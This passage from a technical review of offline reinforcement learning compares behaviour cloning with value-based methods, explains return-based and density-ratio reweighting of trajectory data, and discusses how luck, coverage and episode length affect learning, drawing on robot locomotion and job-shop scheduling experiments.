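They also split each learning history into early, middle and late thirds. On the early data, DQN did best, and Algorithm Distillation never scored above 0.4 on a scale where an expert scores 1. CQL did best on the middle third and on complete histories. Copying was competitive only on the late, near-expert data. In continuous control, the unconstrained method lost its advantage. TD3 did worse than Algorithm Distillation there, while TD3+BC and IQL did better than Algorithm Distillation on most datasets. In XLand-MiniGrid, a harder grid environment, the three value-based methods scored 0.40 to 0.46 and Algorithm Distillation scored 0.22.

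The 2026 study by Abe and colleagues trained one policy to control 16 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. These are average returns over five seeds, without normalisation:

| Data | BC | IQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, forward | 63.3 | 63.4 | 52.1 |
| Expert, backward | 67.2 | 67.1 | 47.9 |
| Expert replay, forward | 49.7 | 54.6 | 55.7 |
| Expert replay, backward | 42.9 | 51.9 | 52.3 |
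| 70% suboptimal, forward | 30.5 | 36.6 | 35.7 |
| 70% suboptimal, backward | 41.4 | 38.7 | 34.8 |

The histograms for forward walking had the expected shapes, with a sharp peak for the expert data and a broad spread for the replay data. In the 70% suboptimal data, many episodes had returns near the bottom and only a few had high ones. But those few were much longer and supplied about 30% of the time steps, so BC trained on far more good behaviour than the episode histogram suggests.

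BC beat both value-based methods on the suboptimal backward data. Part of the reason may be that updates from robots with different bodies can push the shared network in opposite directions. Abe and colleagues found that these conflicts became more common as the share of poor data grew. On the suboptimal forward data, IQL scored 54.5 for the two-legged Unitree H1 when trained on that robot alone, but 6.0 when trained on all 16 robots together.

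They then updated the policy for one group of similarly built robots at a time. On the suboptimal backward data, this raised IQL to 49.6 and BC to 46.3. IQL had been behind BC and was now ahead, although the gap is small compared with the variation between seeds. Grouping also gives the policy more updates, but with the number of updates held equal, IQL still scored 52.0 on the forward data with grouping and 44.2 without it. For pooled robot data, how the robots share a network can matter more than the choice between BC and IQL.

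### A first method for each data shape

These starting points assume that chance has little effect on returns. When luck determines many of the returns, filtered BC and return-conditioned policies will copy actions that were followed by high returns only by chance, so a value-based method is the safer first choice.

| Data shape | Try first | Evidence | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow peak at a high return | BC | BC matched IQL on expert data from 16 robots in 2026 (Abe and colleagues) | Tuned CQL did better on three expert manipulation datasets in 2022 (Kumar and colleagues) |
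| Two clear peaks, with many runs in the upper one | Filtered BC | It averaged 104.3 on medium-expert data in 2022, against 99.1 for CQL (Nguyen and colleagues) | IQL reached 124.2 on ant medium-expert data with a reward at every step in 2025 (Caunhye and Jeewa) |
| Few runs, but many near the target return | Return-conditioned policy | DT did best on 25 pen demonstrations in 2022 (Brandfonbrener and colleagues) | It fails if success requires stitching (Zhou and colleagues) |
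| Broad spread, as in a replay buffer | Value-based | IQL beat BC by 5 and 9 points on replay data in 2026 (Abe and colleagues) | IQL fell to 42.1, behind DT's 66.3, on ant medium-replay data with sparse rewards in 2025 (Caunhye and Jeewa) |
| Mostly low returns with a thin upper tail | Value-based, with BC as a check | IQL scored 36.6 and BC 30.5 on suboptimal forward data in 2026 (Abe and colleagues) | BC led by 41.4 to 38.7 on the backward data |
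| Low returns throughout | Value-based, with a weak constraint | DQN did best on early grid data in 2025 (Tarasov and colleagues) | Without any constraint, TD3 did worse than copying in continuous control |

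## Reweighting the data towards high returns

Low-return trajectories hold a learner back when they make up most of its training examples. One remedy is to sample high-return trajectories more often, which doesn't require changing the learner. Hong and colleagues call the simplest version return weighting. It requires only the returns, adds almost no computation and works with both BC and value-based methods.

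### A new behaviour policy from the same data

Suppose the learner draws trajectory i with weight w_i instead of 1/N, where the weights sum to 1. Each trajectory came from some policy μ_i. The reweighted data then look like the records of a mixture that picks μ_i with probability w_i at the start of a run and follows it to the end. The expected return of this mixture is

J(μ_w) = Σ w_i · J(μ_i)

where J(μ_i) is the expected return of μ_i. Moving weight towards the better policies therefore gives the dataset a better behaviour policy, although nobody has collected anything new.

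Most learners sample single transitions, so the trajectory weights must be converted into transition probabilities. Each transition in trajectory i is sampled with probability w_i / Σ T_j·w_j, where T_j is the length of trajectory j. A trajectory thus supplies training examples in proportion to its weight times its length.

The earlier single-state example shows how weighting affects anchoring. With a share p of good actions, TD3+BC needed λ = 8(1 − p) to reach the good action, and CQL preferred that action only if β was below p. If weighting raises p from 5% to 90%, the required λ falls from 7.6 to 0.8 and the limit on β rises from 0.05 to 0.9. Weighting helps even though it adds no good transitions, because these penalties depend on proportions.

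### Deriving the weights

The expected returns J(μ_i) are unknown, and the dataset has only one observed return, G_i, for each. Hong and colleagues assume a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, so G_i is exactly the expected return of a policy that repeats the trajectory's actions. (Their second version, advantage weighting, first subtracts the return expected from each starting state, to correct for lucky starts.)

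Maximising Σ w_i·G_i alone would put all the weight on the single best trajectory. To spread the weight out, they add the entropy of the weights, −Σ w_i log w_i, which is largest when all the weights are equal:

maximise Σ w_i·G_i − α Σ w_i log w_i, with Σ w_i = 1

At the maximum, shifting a little weight from one trajectory to another changes nothing, so the derivative with respect to every w_i must equal the same constant c:

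G_i − α(log w_i + 1) = c

Solving for w_i and making the weights sum to 1 gives

w_i = exp(G_i/α) / Σ exp(G_j/α)

The temperature α sets how sharply the weights favour high returns. When α is near zero, only the best trajectory is sampled, and when α is very high, sampling becomes uniform again. A trajectory whose return is higher than another's by α gets e (about 2.7) times the weight.

Since returns differ in scale from task to task, Hong and colleagues first rescale them so that the worst trajectory in the dataset scores 0 and the best scores 1. They then use α = 0.1 for IQL and TD3+BC and α = 0.2 for CQL in every environment.

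### Five good trajectories among a hundred

In a dataset of 100 trajectories of equal length, where 5 have a return of 1 and 95 have a return of 0, each good trajectory gets e^(1/α) times the weight of a poor one. The last column below is 1/Σw_i², a standard measure of how many equally weighted trajectories would be as informative as the weighted set.

| Temperature α | Weight on the five good trajectories | Effective number of trajectories |
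|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 5% | 100 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 89 |
| 0.34 | 50% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 88.7% | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 5.0 |

The middle column is also the expected return of the reweighted behaviour policy, which rises from 0.05 to 0.999. However, at α = 0.1 the learner trains almost entirely on five trajectories. If each has 1,000 steps, a million updates with batches of 256 would use each of those 5,000 transitions about 51,000 times, so a network could easily memorise them.

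Reweighting also makes the estimate of the mixture's return less certain. The Hoeffding bound that Hong and colleagues use depends on Σw_i², and its 95% margin grows from 0.14 under uniform sampling to 0.61 at α = 0.1. Even this margin is too narrow when returns involve luck, because the bound assumes that the weights were chosen without looking at the returns.

Rescaling by the best trajectory also lets a single incorrect return distort the weights. Suppose a logging error gives a 101st trajectory a return of 2. The five good trajectories then rescale to 0.5, and at α = 0.1 the faulty one gets 96% of the weight. Inspecting the top few recordings and calculating the effective number before training can reveal such problems.

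In the 2023 tests with IQL, return weighting beat uniform sampling at temperatures from 0.01 to 1, so the temperature did not need careful tuning. But the good runs in those datasets came from one expert and began from a narrow range of positions, so they were largely interchangeable. Good runs by several operators from different starting positions would be harder to replace.

### The controlled mixing experiments

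Hong and colleagues built 32 datasets for these tests in 2023. For each of four robots (ant, halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d), they mixed random data with expert or medium data, which made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the time steps. They trained BC, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC on each mixture for a million updates with five random seeds, then ran each policy for 20 episodes. The table shows the policies' scores on the expert mixtures, averaged over the four robots, on a scale where the expert scores 1.

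| Expert data | BC, uniform | BC, weighted | CQL, uniform | CQL, weighted | TD3+BC, uniform | TD3+BC, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.02 | 0.16 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 1.08 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |

With 10% expert data, return weighting raised BC and CQL scores from near the bottom of the scale to expert level. Results on the medium mixtures were similar. On hopper data with 10% medium steps, BC's score rose from 0.05 to 0.57, slightly above its 0.52 on the pure medium data.

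The mixtures in the 1% row contain about ten expert runs, and sampling these more often barely improved BC, which only copies the data. CQL reached 0.55 with the same runs. One likely reason is that its value estimates also draw on the random data, which still supply about 40% of the examples at α = 0.2.

CQL went against the trend on ant data with 50% expert steps, where its score fell from 0.83 to 0.53 with return weighting. This drop accounts for the low CQL average in the last row. Advantage weighting scored 1.26 on the same data. The two weightings performed alike almost everywhere else, as expected when all trajectories start in similar positions, so an unstable training run is a more likely cause of the drop than the weights.

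Hong and colleagues also tried drawing half of every batch from the high-return part of the data and half from the rest. This helped a little at every ratio but fell far short of return weighting. The 50% row suggests why, since BC averaged only 0.32 there even though half its examples already came from an expert.

### Why a top-10% filter works on one robot and fails on another

Filtered BC seems to do the same job as return weighting, only with a sharp cut-off. The BC scores for two robots show how different the results can be:

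| Expert data | Hopper, uniform | Hopper, top 10% | Hopper, weighted | HalfCheetah, uniform | HalfCheetah, top 10% | HalfCheetah, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.86 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

All halfcheetah runs are equally long, so in the 10% mixture the filter keeps exactly the expert runs and matches return weighting. In the 5% mixture, half of the runs it keeps are random-policy runs, and BC scores no better than it does without a filter.

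Random runs are short in the hopper mixtures, so expert runs make up a much smaller share of the episodes. With 5% expert data, only 51 of the 43,029 episodes are expert runs, so about 99% of the top tenth of episodes by return are random. Expert runs supply at most a third of the steps that the filter keeps, and almost all the first actions in the kept episodes are still random, so the hopper usually falls early under the learned policy.

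Return weighting doesn't need such a cut-off. If the returns of random runs rescale to about 0 and those of expert runs to about 1, then at α = 0.1 the 51 expert runs supply 99.9% of the training steps and 96% of the first actions. Keeping only the top 0.1% of episodes could achieve much the same, but choosing that figure requires knowing how many good runs there are.

The halfcheetah score of 0.40 at 50% is harder to explain. At 50%, the filter leaves about 100 expert runs, the same number as in the 10% mixture, where BC scored 0.77. Keeping only the best expert runs may have narrowed the range of states in the data, or the difference may be noise between training runs.

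### Ordinary benchmark data and the role of RPSV

Hong and colleagues built the mixtures to be difficult, with a smaller share of good trajectories than most standard D4RL datasets. They found in 2023 that a randomly chosen training run with return weighting had an above 70% chance of beating one with uniform sampling on the mixtures, but only about an even chance on 30 of the standard datasets.

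Averaged over the 24 locomotion datasets, CQL's published scores barely rose with reweighting, from 0.78 to 0.80. TD3+BC rose from 0.74 to 0.81, but nearly all of that gain came from five datasets, three of them for hopper. BC gained the most, from 0.60 to 0.74, because its performance depends directly on the behaviour policy. The value-based learners still scored higher than BC when all of them used the weights.

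RPSV, which measures how far the better returns rise above the mean, only partly predicts these gains. Hong and colleagues found that among datasets with similar mean returns, the gain from weighting grew with RPSV. For example, in the hopper expert mixtures, whose mean returns stay close to zero until the expert share reaches 50%, BC gained 0.12 at an RPSV of 0.0003, 0.83 at 0.0014 and 1.00 at 0.0029. The number of expert runs also rises with RPSV in these mixtures, so these results don't separate their effects.

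When datasets have different mean returns, the one with the higher RPSV can gain less from weighting. Hopper medium-expert has 45 times the RPSV of the 5% expert mixture, but weighting improved CQL's score by 0.01 on medium-expert and by 0.89 on the mixture. CQL already scored 0.99 on medium-expert with uniform sampling. A high RPSV therefore suggests trying weights only if the learner's score under uniform sampling is still well below the returns of the best trajectories.

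### Weights in proportion to return

*Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning via Data Rebalancing* (Yue, Kang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a gentler scheme called ReD (return-based data rebalance). ReD rescales returns to between 0 and 1 and samples each transition in proportion to its trajectory's rescaled return plus a constant b. Doubling the rescaled return at most doubles the weight, whereas the exponential rule with α = 0.1 gives a return of 1 about 148 times the weight of a return of 0.5.

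They argue that resampling changes how often actions appear but cannot add actions that were never recorded, so a learner that stays close to the resampled data still avoids untested actions. As good actions become more common, an ordinary penalty for leaving the data behaves more like the support constraint discussed earlier. However, the support stays the same only if every trajectory keeps some weight. With b = 0, the worst trajectory gets none, and in the example of 100 trajectories, all 95 poor ones would get no weight. With b = 0.2, the good ones together get 24% of the weight, and the effective number of trajectories is 57.

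Yue and colleagues tested ReD in 2022 with five seeds and left every other setting of the learners alone. These are averages over hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d, with the expert at 100:

| Dataset type | CQL | CQL with ReD | IQL | IQL with ReD | TD3+BC | TD3+BC with ReD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 67.7 | 67.0 | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| medium-replay | 74.3 | 77.2 | 67.4 | 74.9 | 58.8 | 68.1 |
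| medium-expert | 84.4 | 95.5 | 96.3 | 103.1 | 100.7 | 103.1 |

The gains appear on datasets produced by several policies of different quality, but not on the medium data, which came from a single policy. Training IQL took 29 minutes with ReD and 28 without. With CQL, return-based sampling raised the total score over the nine datasets from 679 to 719. Two variants raised it less, to 698 when sampling by the reward of each transition and to 685 when keeping only the top 10%.

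Methods that change the penalty itself have since overtaken this result on some data. On hopper medium-replay, ReD raised TD3+BC from 58.1 to 77.4 in 2022, and Hong and colleagues' return weighting raised it from 59 to 95 in 2023. The 2026 method described earlier, which replaces poor copying targets, took the same learner to 101.4. Reweighting is easier to add, because Yue and colleagues needed to change fewer than ten lines of code.

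### Density-ratio weighting for varied starts and small datasets

Both schemes give every transition in a trajectory the same weight and need a meaningful return for the whole trajectory. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Hong, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions with density-ratio weighting, which trains a neural network to assign a weight w(s, a) to each state-action pair. The weight represents how often a better policy would visit that pair relative to how often it appears in the dataset.

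The network maximises the weighted average reward, subject to the constraint that the weight flowing into each state matches the weight flowing out. Suppose ten unrewarded steps lead to a step with a reward of 1. Without the constraint, the network would put all the weight on the last step, which no policy can reach without taking the other ten. The constraint forces any weight on the last step to extend back through the steps before it.

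The method enforces this balance through a penalty. A second penalty keeps the weighted data close to the original, so that the network doesn't concentrate the weight on a few rare transitions. The method trains the weights and the policy at the same time.

The 2023 tests covered 72 imbalanced datasets, using CQL, IQL and TD3+BC with three seeds:

- On 32 mixtures with similar starting states, density-ratio weights beat uniform sampling but did not beat advantage weighting on their own.
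- On 8 mixtures cut to 50,000 transitions, a twentieth of the usual size, they clearly beat advantage weighting with CQL and roughly equalled it with IQL and TD3+BC.
- On 32 mixtures of short segments with varied starting states, they beat every alternative tested.

Trajectory returns are least reliable in the last group, because a weak policy that starts in a good position can get a higher return than a strong policy that starts in a bad one. Advantage weighting is meant to correct for this, but it estimates the value of each starting position from the same short segments. Hong, Kumar and colleagues recommend advantage weighting as the initial sampling distribution for training the density-ratio weights.

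The method has no theoretical guarantee, and it enforces the flow requirement only on average. It also needs extra networks and has penalty strengths to tune. When trajectories are complete and start from similar states, the exponential rule gives much of the benefit with only one setting to tune.

### Scoring and filtering methods from 2025

*Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum Learning-Based Trajectory Valuation* (Abolfazli, Song and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the data is already split into a small, better "target" dataset and a large, poorer "source" dataset. Its method, CLTV, first trains a network to score each source transition by its resemblance to the target data, and blends that score into the reward. It then ranks the source trajectories repeatedly during training. A trajectory ranks highly if it has a high return and if the policy being learned agrees with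 a policy for the target data. The learner trains on the top-ranked trajectories together with the whole target dataset.

They tested it on mixtures with 10% target transitions for four robots. Each robot had three mixtures (random with medium, random with expert, and medium with expert), and each test used five seeds. Averaged over all twelve mixtures, these were the scores:

| Method | With CQL | With IQL |
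|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 32.6 | 58.4 |
| Hong and colleagues' weighting, as re-run in 2025 | 34.5 | 57.4 |
| CLTV | 61.8 | 71.2 |

CLTV scored well ahead, but the comparison favours it because only CLTV receives the better data as a separate, labelled set. BC trained on the good data alone would be a more demanding comparison. In 2023, a top-10% filter isolated the expert runs in a halfcheetah dataset with 10% expert data, and BC scored 77. On a mixture with the same nominal composition, CLTV scored 16.3 with IQL and 10.4 with CQL.

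The scoring step may contribute less than its complexity suggests. It is meant to find transitions whose outcome would be more likely in the target environment than in the source environment, but both parts of each mixture come from the same simulated robot, so a perfect scorer would find no difference. In Abolfazli and colleagues' ablation on ant, scoring alone reached about 50 on two of the mixtures, while the full method reached about 100. Adding the target data to every selection could explain much of that increase.

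The 2025 re-run also conflicts with the original return-weighting results. On hopper with 10% expert data, weighting raised CQL's score from 14 to 103 in 2023, but in the re-run the two scores were 22.5 and 22.6. The mixing procedure is one possible cause, since a dataset mixed by transitions instead of whole episodes may no longer have meaningful returns. The temperature or the code could also differ. Until someone repeats both experiments under the same conditions, a new user should check that the weights improve results on their own data.

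*Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) takes a simpler approach. It calculates each episode's average reward per step and keeps only the episodes above the mean. A second version uses discounted rewards. The paper reports improvements for BEAR, TD3+BC and IQL on D4RL tasks. The filter has no percentage or temperature to choose, and dividing by length lets it compare episodes of different lengths.

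The hopper mixture with 5% expert data suggests that the filter can't handle every imbalance. Chen and colleagues argue that it can, since some episodes are always better than others. But the few expert runs in this mixture barely raise the mean return, so the threshold stays close to the return of a typical random run. If the random runs' returns are spread evenly around the threshold, about half of those runs pass, and the expert share of the steps rises only from 5% to about 10%.

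Ranking episodes by reward per step can also put them in the wrong order when survival matters. A hopper that lunges forward, earns 4 per step and falls after 100 steps has a return of 400. A steady run that earns 3.3 per step for 1,000 steps has a return of 3,300, but ranks below the lunge. Filtering by reward per step suits tasks with fixed episode lengths, or datasets with many good runs and many poor ones.

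### Good segments inside bad trajectories

Abolfazli and colleagues object that weighting by return neglects valuable transitions in low-return trajectories. For example, a robot may cross a room perfectly and then drop the object it is carrying. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each step of the failed run gets 1/22,026 of the weight of a step in a successful run at α = 0.1, even though stitching needs good segments like the room crossing. Return weighting also can't help when trajectories with equal returns each contain a different good part, because it weights them equally.

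The ant mazes are the clearest evidence for this objection. In 2022, ReD improved IQL on four smaller mazes but lowered its score from 42.3 to 14.6 on the large-play dataset. Ordinary IQL scored 32.6 when trained again, so chance may explain some of the drop, but not most of it. When Yue and colleagues set b to zero, which removed every failed run, the total score over six mazes fell from 367 to 242. They suggest that the value function learns from failed runs to distinguish promising states from poor ones. Without failed runs, nearly every recorded state appears to lead to success.

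Their remedy, DeReD, trains in two stages. In the first, IQL learns from uniformly sampled data. The second freezes the final layer of the policy and value networks and briefly trains the earlier layers on reweighted data, at a tenth of the original learning rate. This raised the large-play score to 49.2 and the six-maze total to 409 in the 2022 tests. On the locomotion datasets, DeReD scored slightly below plain ReD, which suggests the extra stage is worthwhile mainly when rewards are sparse and tasks are long.

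Another approach is to evaluate individual actions instead of whole trajectories. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, trained a policy to copy a recorded action only if its estimated value exceeded that of the actions the current policy would choose. The policy can then learn from a good action even if the trajectory later failed. Density-ratio weighting has a similar advantage because it weights each state-action pair without regard to the final return of its trajectory.

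Grigsby and Qi built datasets from five simulated control tasks, with up to 6.95 million transitions, of which only 100,000 came from experts. The filter rejected more than half of the data in a typical task and as much as 90% in some. At 90%, a batch of 256 contains only about 26 useful examples, which makes training unstable. They therefore used two samplers. The value networks still learned from uniform samples, while the policy learned from transitions drawn in proportion to their latest estimated advantage. With this change, agents learned strong policies from data in which poor actions outnumbered expert ones by nearly 65 to 1.

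Judging single actions makes the method depend on the value estimates again. Grigsby and Qi observed that many estimated advantages were so close to zero that random error decided whether an action passed. Weighting actions by the exponential of their advantage avoids the sharp cut-off, but this proved sensitive to its settings in their 2021 tests. Of nine versions, the one that did best on walker2d medium-expert data, with a return of 4,509, did worst on hopper, with a return of 26.

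Reweighting only part of the training objective is less promising. One option is to relax the penalty on poor transitions while still using them to improve the policy. In 2023, Hong, Kumar and colleagues found that weighting both the value term and the penalty worked better than weighting the penalty alone. They suspect that when the penalty is weak in low-weight states, the policy exploits actions whose values are overestimated. In 2025, Chen and colleagues constrained the policy only on the better data and also got unsatisfactory results. Poor trajectories can therefore still help to train the value function, but the policy needs to be constrained wherever it learns from them.

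## When the return distribution misleads: luck, coverage and episode length

Filtering and weighting trajectories by return both rely on high returns indicating good actions. But returns also depend on chance, the starting state and episode length. They also don't show which actions a dataset covers, so a dataset with low returns can be better training data than one with high returns.

### A filter that keeps the worse action

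Hong and colleagues describe a task with a single decision. Action A always gives a return of 0.6, while action B gives 1 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 0.5. Suppose each action makes up half of a dataset. Keeping only the runs with a return above 0.8 removes every run with action A and half of the runs with action B. A policy that copies the filtered data always chooses B and gets an average return of 0.5, compared with 0.55 for a policy that copies the whole dataset.

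The filtered runs have an average return of 1, twice what the policy will earn. Collecting more data doesn't help here, though it would have helped with the single lucky try in the earlier example from Rashidinejad and colleagues. The filter keeps all of B's wins and discards all of its losses, so the error is just as large with a million runs.

Return weighting makes the same mistake more gradually. At a temperature of 0.2, B's share of the weight rises from 50% to 79%, and at 0.1 it rises to 96%. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 would also choose B, which is why return-conditioned policies need nearly deterministic outcomes.

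A value-based learner gets this example right on unweighted data, where it averages B's wins and losses and estimates 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. If it samples the data with return weights, it also picks the wrong action. At a temperature of 0.1, it draws about 22,000 wins for every loss, so it estimates B at almost 1. Training the value networks on uniform samples and only the policy on weighted ones, as Grigsby and Qi did in 2021, keeps the estimates correct.

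### Correcting for easy starts

Some luck comes from the starting position, and advantage weighting can remove much of it. The method replaces each trajectory's return G with an advantage:

A = G − V(s₀)

Here V(s₀) is the behaviour policy's expected return from the starting state s₀. Hong and colleagues estimate it with a linear regression of the recorded returns on the starting states. They weight each trajectory in proportion to exp(A/α), the same rule as before with the advantage A in place of the return.

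In the following example, a weak and a strong operator each make the same number of runs from an easy start and a hard one.

| Start | Operator | Return | Average return from this start | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Weak | 0.7 | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| Easy | Strong | 1.0 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| Hard | Weak | 0.0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Hard | Strong | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.25 |

At a temperature of 0.1, return weighting gives the weak operator's easy runs about 7 times the weight of the strong operator's hard runs. Advantage weighting instead gives the strong operator's hard runs about 55 times the weight of the weak operator's easy runs.

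The correction doesn't remove the effect of luck that comes after the start. In the two-action task, every run starts in the same state, so V(s₀) is 0.55 for all of them. Subtracting 0.55 from every return leaves the relative weights unchanged, and B still gets 96%.

Advantage weighting can also fail to reward real skill. If the strong operator always worked from the easy start, the regression would attribute the high returns to the position, and the strong operator's runs would get no extra weight. A linear regression is also inaccurate for starts whose difficulty doesn't change linearly with the coordinates, such as two nearby points on opposite sides of a maze wall.

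In 2023 Hong and colleagues tested how much random transitions matter in practice on three simple control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar), replacing each action with a random one 10% of the time. They could only test CQL, because their implementations of IQL and TD3+BC didn't support discrete actions. Return weighting and advantage weighting both still beat uniform sampling.

This kind of noise is fairly mild. It replaces about 20 actions in a 200-step run, and between 16 and 24 in most runs, so it affects good and bad policies about equally. A task where a single chance event decides the return, such as whether a gripped object slips, is closer to the two-action example. The 2023 test doesn't show that weighting is safe for such tasks.

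### Trajectory quality and state-action coverage

Luck can make a dataset look more useful than it is. Broad coverage can do the reverse, because a learner that estimates values can combine good actions from runs that all ended badly. Schweighofer, Dinu and colleagues (2022), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced two measures that separate these properties. The first is trajectory quality:

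TQ = (mean return − random mean) / (expert mean − random mean)

This is the normalised score, applied to a dataset instead of a policy. The random mean comes from a dataset that a random policy collected, and the expert mean from one collected by the best policy found in online training. The second measure is state-action coverage:

SACo = distinct state-action pairs in the dataset / distinct pairs in a reference dataset

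The reference should come from the same task and have the same number of steps. Schweighofer and colleagues used an online agent's replay buffer, which they expected to be the most varied dataset. For large datasets, they estimated the counts with HyperLogLog, an algorithm that avoids storing every pair.

SACo counts distinct state-action pairs but doesn't measure whether they connect. In the earlier example with two trajectories, both datasets contain four distinct pairs, but stitching works only in the one where the trajectories share a middle state. For robots with continuous states and actions, almost every recorded pair is unique, so the count is close to the number of steps unless similar pairs are first grouped into bins.

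In their 2022 experiments, Schweighofer and colleagues used six deterministic environments: two control tasks, two grid worlds and two simplified Atari games. They collected data in each environment from a random policy, an expert, a mixture of 80% random and 20% expert data, an expert that took random actions 20% of the time, and a replay buffer. Five repetitions of each combination produced 150 datasets. They trained nine algorithms five times on each dataset, for a total of 6,750 runs.

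| Algorithms | How they learn | Datasets on which they did well in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| BC | Copies the recorded actions | High TQ |
| DQN, QRDQN, REM | Q-learning with no offline constraint | High SACo |
| BCQ, CQL, CRR | Q-learning that stays close to the data | High TQ, high SACo, or moderate levels of both |
| BVE, MCE | Estimate the behaviour policy's values, then choose the best action | Mostly high SACo, but results varied widely between tasks |

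Expert data had the highest trajectory quality (TQ) and low state-action coverage (SACo), while random and mixed data had the opposite profile. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that most algorithms did well on replay data because it balanced the two. The algorithms' scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tested policies in the environment during training and reported the best one.

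Two other groups also found that returns alone were a poor guide. Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, tested two offline Q-learning algorithms and concluded that it is desirable for a dataset to combine some coverage with some closeness to the optimal policy. Hong and colleagues (2023) found that the performance of offline algorithms rose with a dataset's average return up to a point, then began to fall. They suspect that the datasets with the highest averages covered too few states and actions.

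### Training on random schedules

An example from factory scheduling shows how much more coverage can matter than returns. In job-shop scheduling, each job is a series of operations that must run in order on particular machines, and the aim is to finish the last operation as early as possible. In the flexible version, several machines can handle the same operation, so the scheduler must also choose between them.

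For this problem, *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) introduces an offline method called CDQAC. At each step, its policy assigns one operation to a free machine. The reward is minus the amount by which that assignment lengthens the schedule, so maximising the return minimises the schedule's length. The method combines CQL's penalty with value networks that predict a range of possible returns for each assignment. It updates the policy once for every four updates of the value networks, to reduce the harm from early errors in their estimates.

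The researchers generated 500 flexible scheduling problems in each of three sizes, from 10 jobs on 5 machines to 20 jobs on 10 machines. They produced one dataset of training schedules with simple dispatching rules (such as choosing the machine with the shortest processing time), another with a genetic algorithm that improves a population of 200 schedules over 100 generations, and a third by choosing assignments at random. A fourth dataset combined schedules from the rules and the genetic algorithm.

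The gaps below are the percentages by which schedules exceed the best known length, averaged over all test problems and training sizes. The second column gives the best result of the methods that produced the data. A policy either built one schedule or built 100 and kept the best. TQ here is scaled from the worst to the best recorded schedule for each problem, and SACo is measured relative to the data from dispatching rules.

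| Training data | Gap of the data's source | Gap of the policy, one schedule | Gap of the policy, best of 100 | TQ | SACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 14.13 | 12.34 | 6.57 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.74 | 13.06 | 6.43 | 0.89 | 2.96 |
| Rules and genetic algorithm | 6.74 | 11.31 | 5.87 | 0.81 | 3.96 |
| Random | 28.16 | 10.68 | 5.86 | 0.58 | 7.70 |

The policy trained on random schedules performed best. A single schedule it built had a gap of 10.68%, compared with 28.16% for the best schedule from the random heuristic. The genetic algorithm's data had the highest TQ, but the policy trained on it performed worst when each policy built one schedule.

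The genetic algorithm itself was harder to beat. When the policy trained on its data built one schedule, the gap was 13.06%, nearly twice the algorithm's 6.74%. The policy did better than the algorithm, with a gap of 6.43%, only when it built 100 schedules and kept the best.

Van Remmerden and colleagues also checked whether their method happened to suit purely random data. They made four more datasets using dispatching rules that took a random action 10% or 20% of the time, each with and without the genetic algorithm's schedules. The dataset that combined those schedules with the 20% random rules had the highest SACo, 8.38, and the smallest gap, 10.45%. Its lead over the random data was not statistically significant, but it shows that mostly sensible data with some added randomness can do as well as purely random data.

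Across the eight datasets, the Spearman correlation between SACo and the gap was −0.946. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so −1 would mean that the gap shrank with every increase in coverage. For TQ the correlation was 0.157, which is indistinguishable from no relationship.

Dataset size probably accounts for much of the difference in SACo between the random data, which had 100 schedules per problem, and the dispatching rules, which had 16. But size can't explain the whole ranking, because the genetic algorithm supplied 200 schedules per problem and still covered less than half as many distinct pairs as the random data.

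The benefit also depended on the learner. IQL had its worst result on the random data, with a gap of 21.34% for a single schedule. Van Remmerden and colleagues link this to how IQL trains. It never uses the values of unrecorded actions in its training targets, so it gains less from data that help correct those values. BC did best on the genetic algorithm's data, with a gap of 13.91%, compared with 21.85% on the random data.

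### What made random schedules useful

Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute the success of random data to two features of scheduling. The reward at every step matches the true objective, and every schedule for a given problem has the same number of steps, however poor its choices are. They tested this explanation by removing each feature on the smallest problems. These are the gaps for one schedule, in per cent:

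| Training data | Standard | Early termination | Every penalty set to −1 | Reward only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 11.92 | 27.41 | 19.77 | 13.73 |
| Genetic algorithm | 11.94 | 38.04 | 17.60 | 12.87 |
| Rules and genetic algorithm | 11.94 | 33.78 | 17.74 | 12.89 |
| Random | 11.61 | 39.11 | 20.48 | 13.74 |

Random data went from best to worst in all three tests. Early termination, which gave each recording a 10% chance of stopping at every step, did the most harm. These problems take about 50 steps, so only about one schedule in 200 would have reached the end, leaving the learner almost no examples of late decisions. Setting every penalty to −1 hid the difference between a short delay and a long one, which a learner needs to pick out the good parts of bad schedules.

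Some of the differences are too small to support a ranking. In the standard setting, random data led by only 0.3 points, while the standard deviation between training runs was about 0.4. When the reward came only at the end, random data and dispatching rules were practically tied. The larger effects fit the explanation better, although they also show that losing late decisions greatly reduces performance with every dataset.

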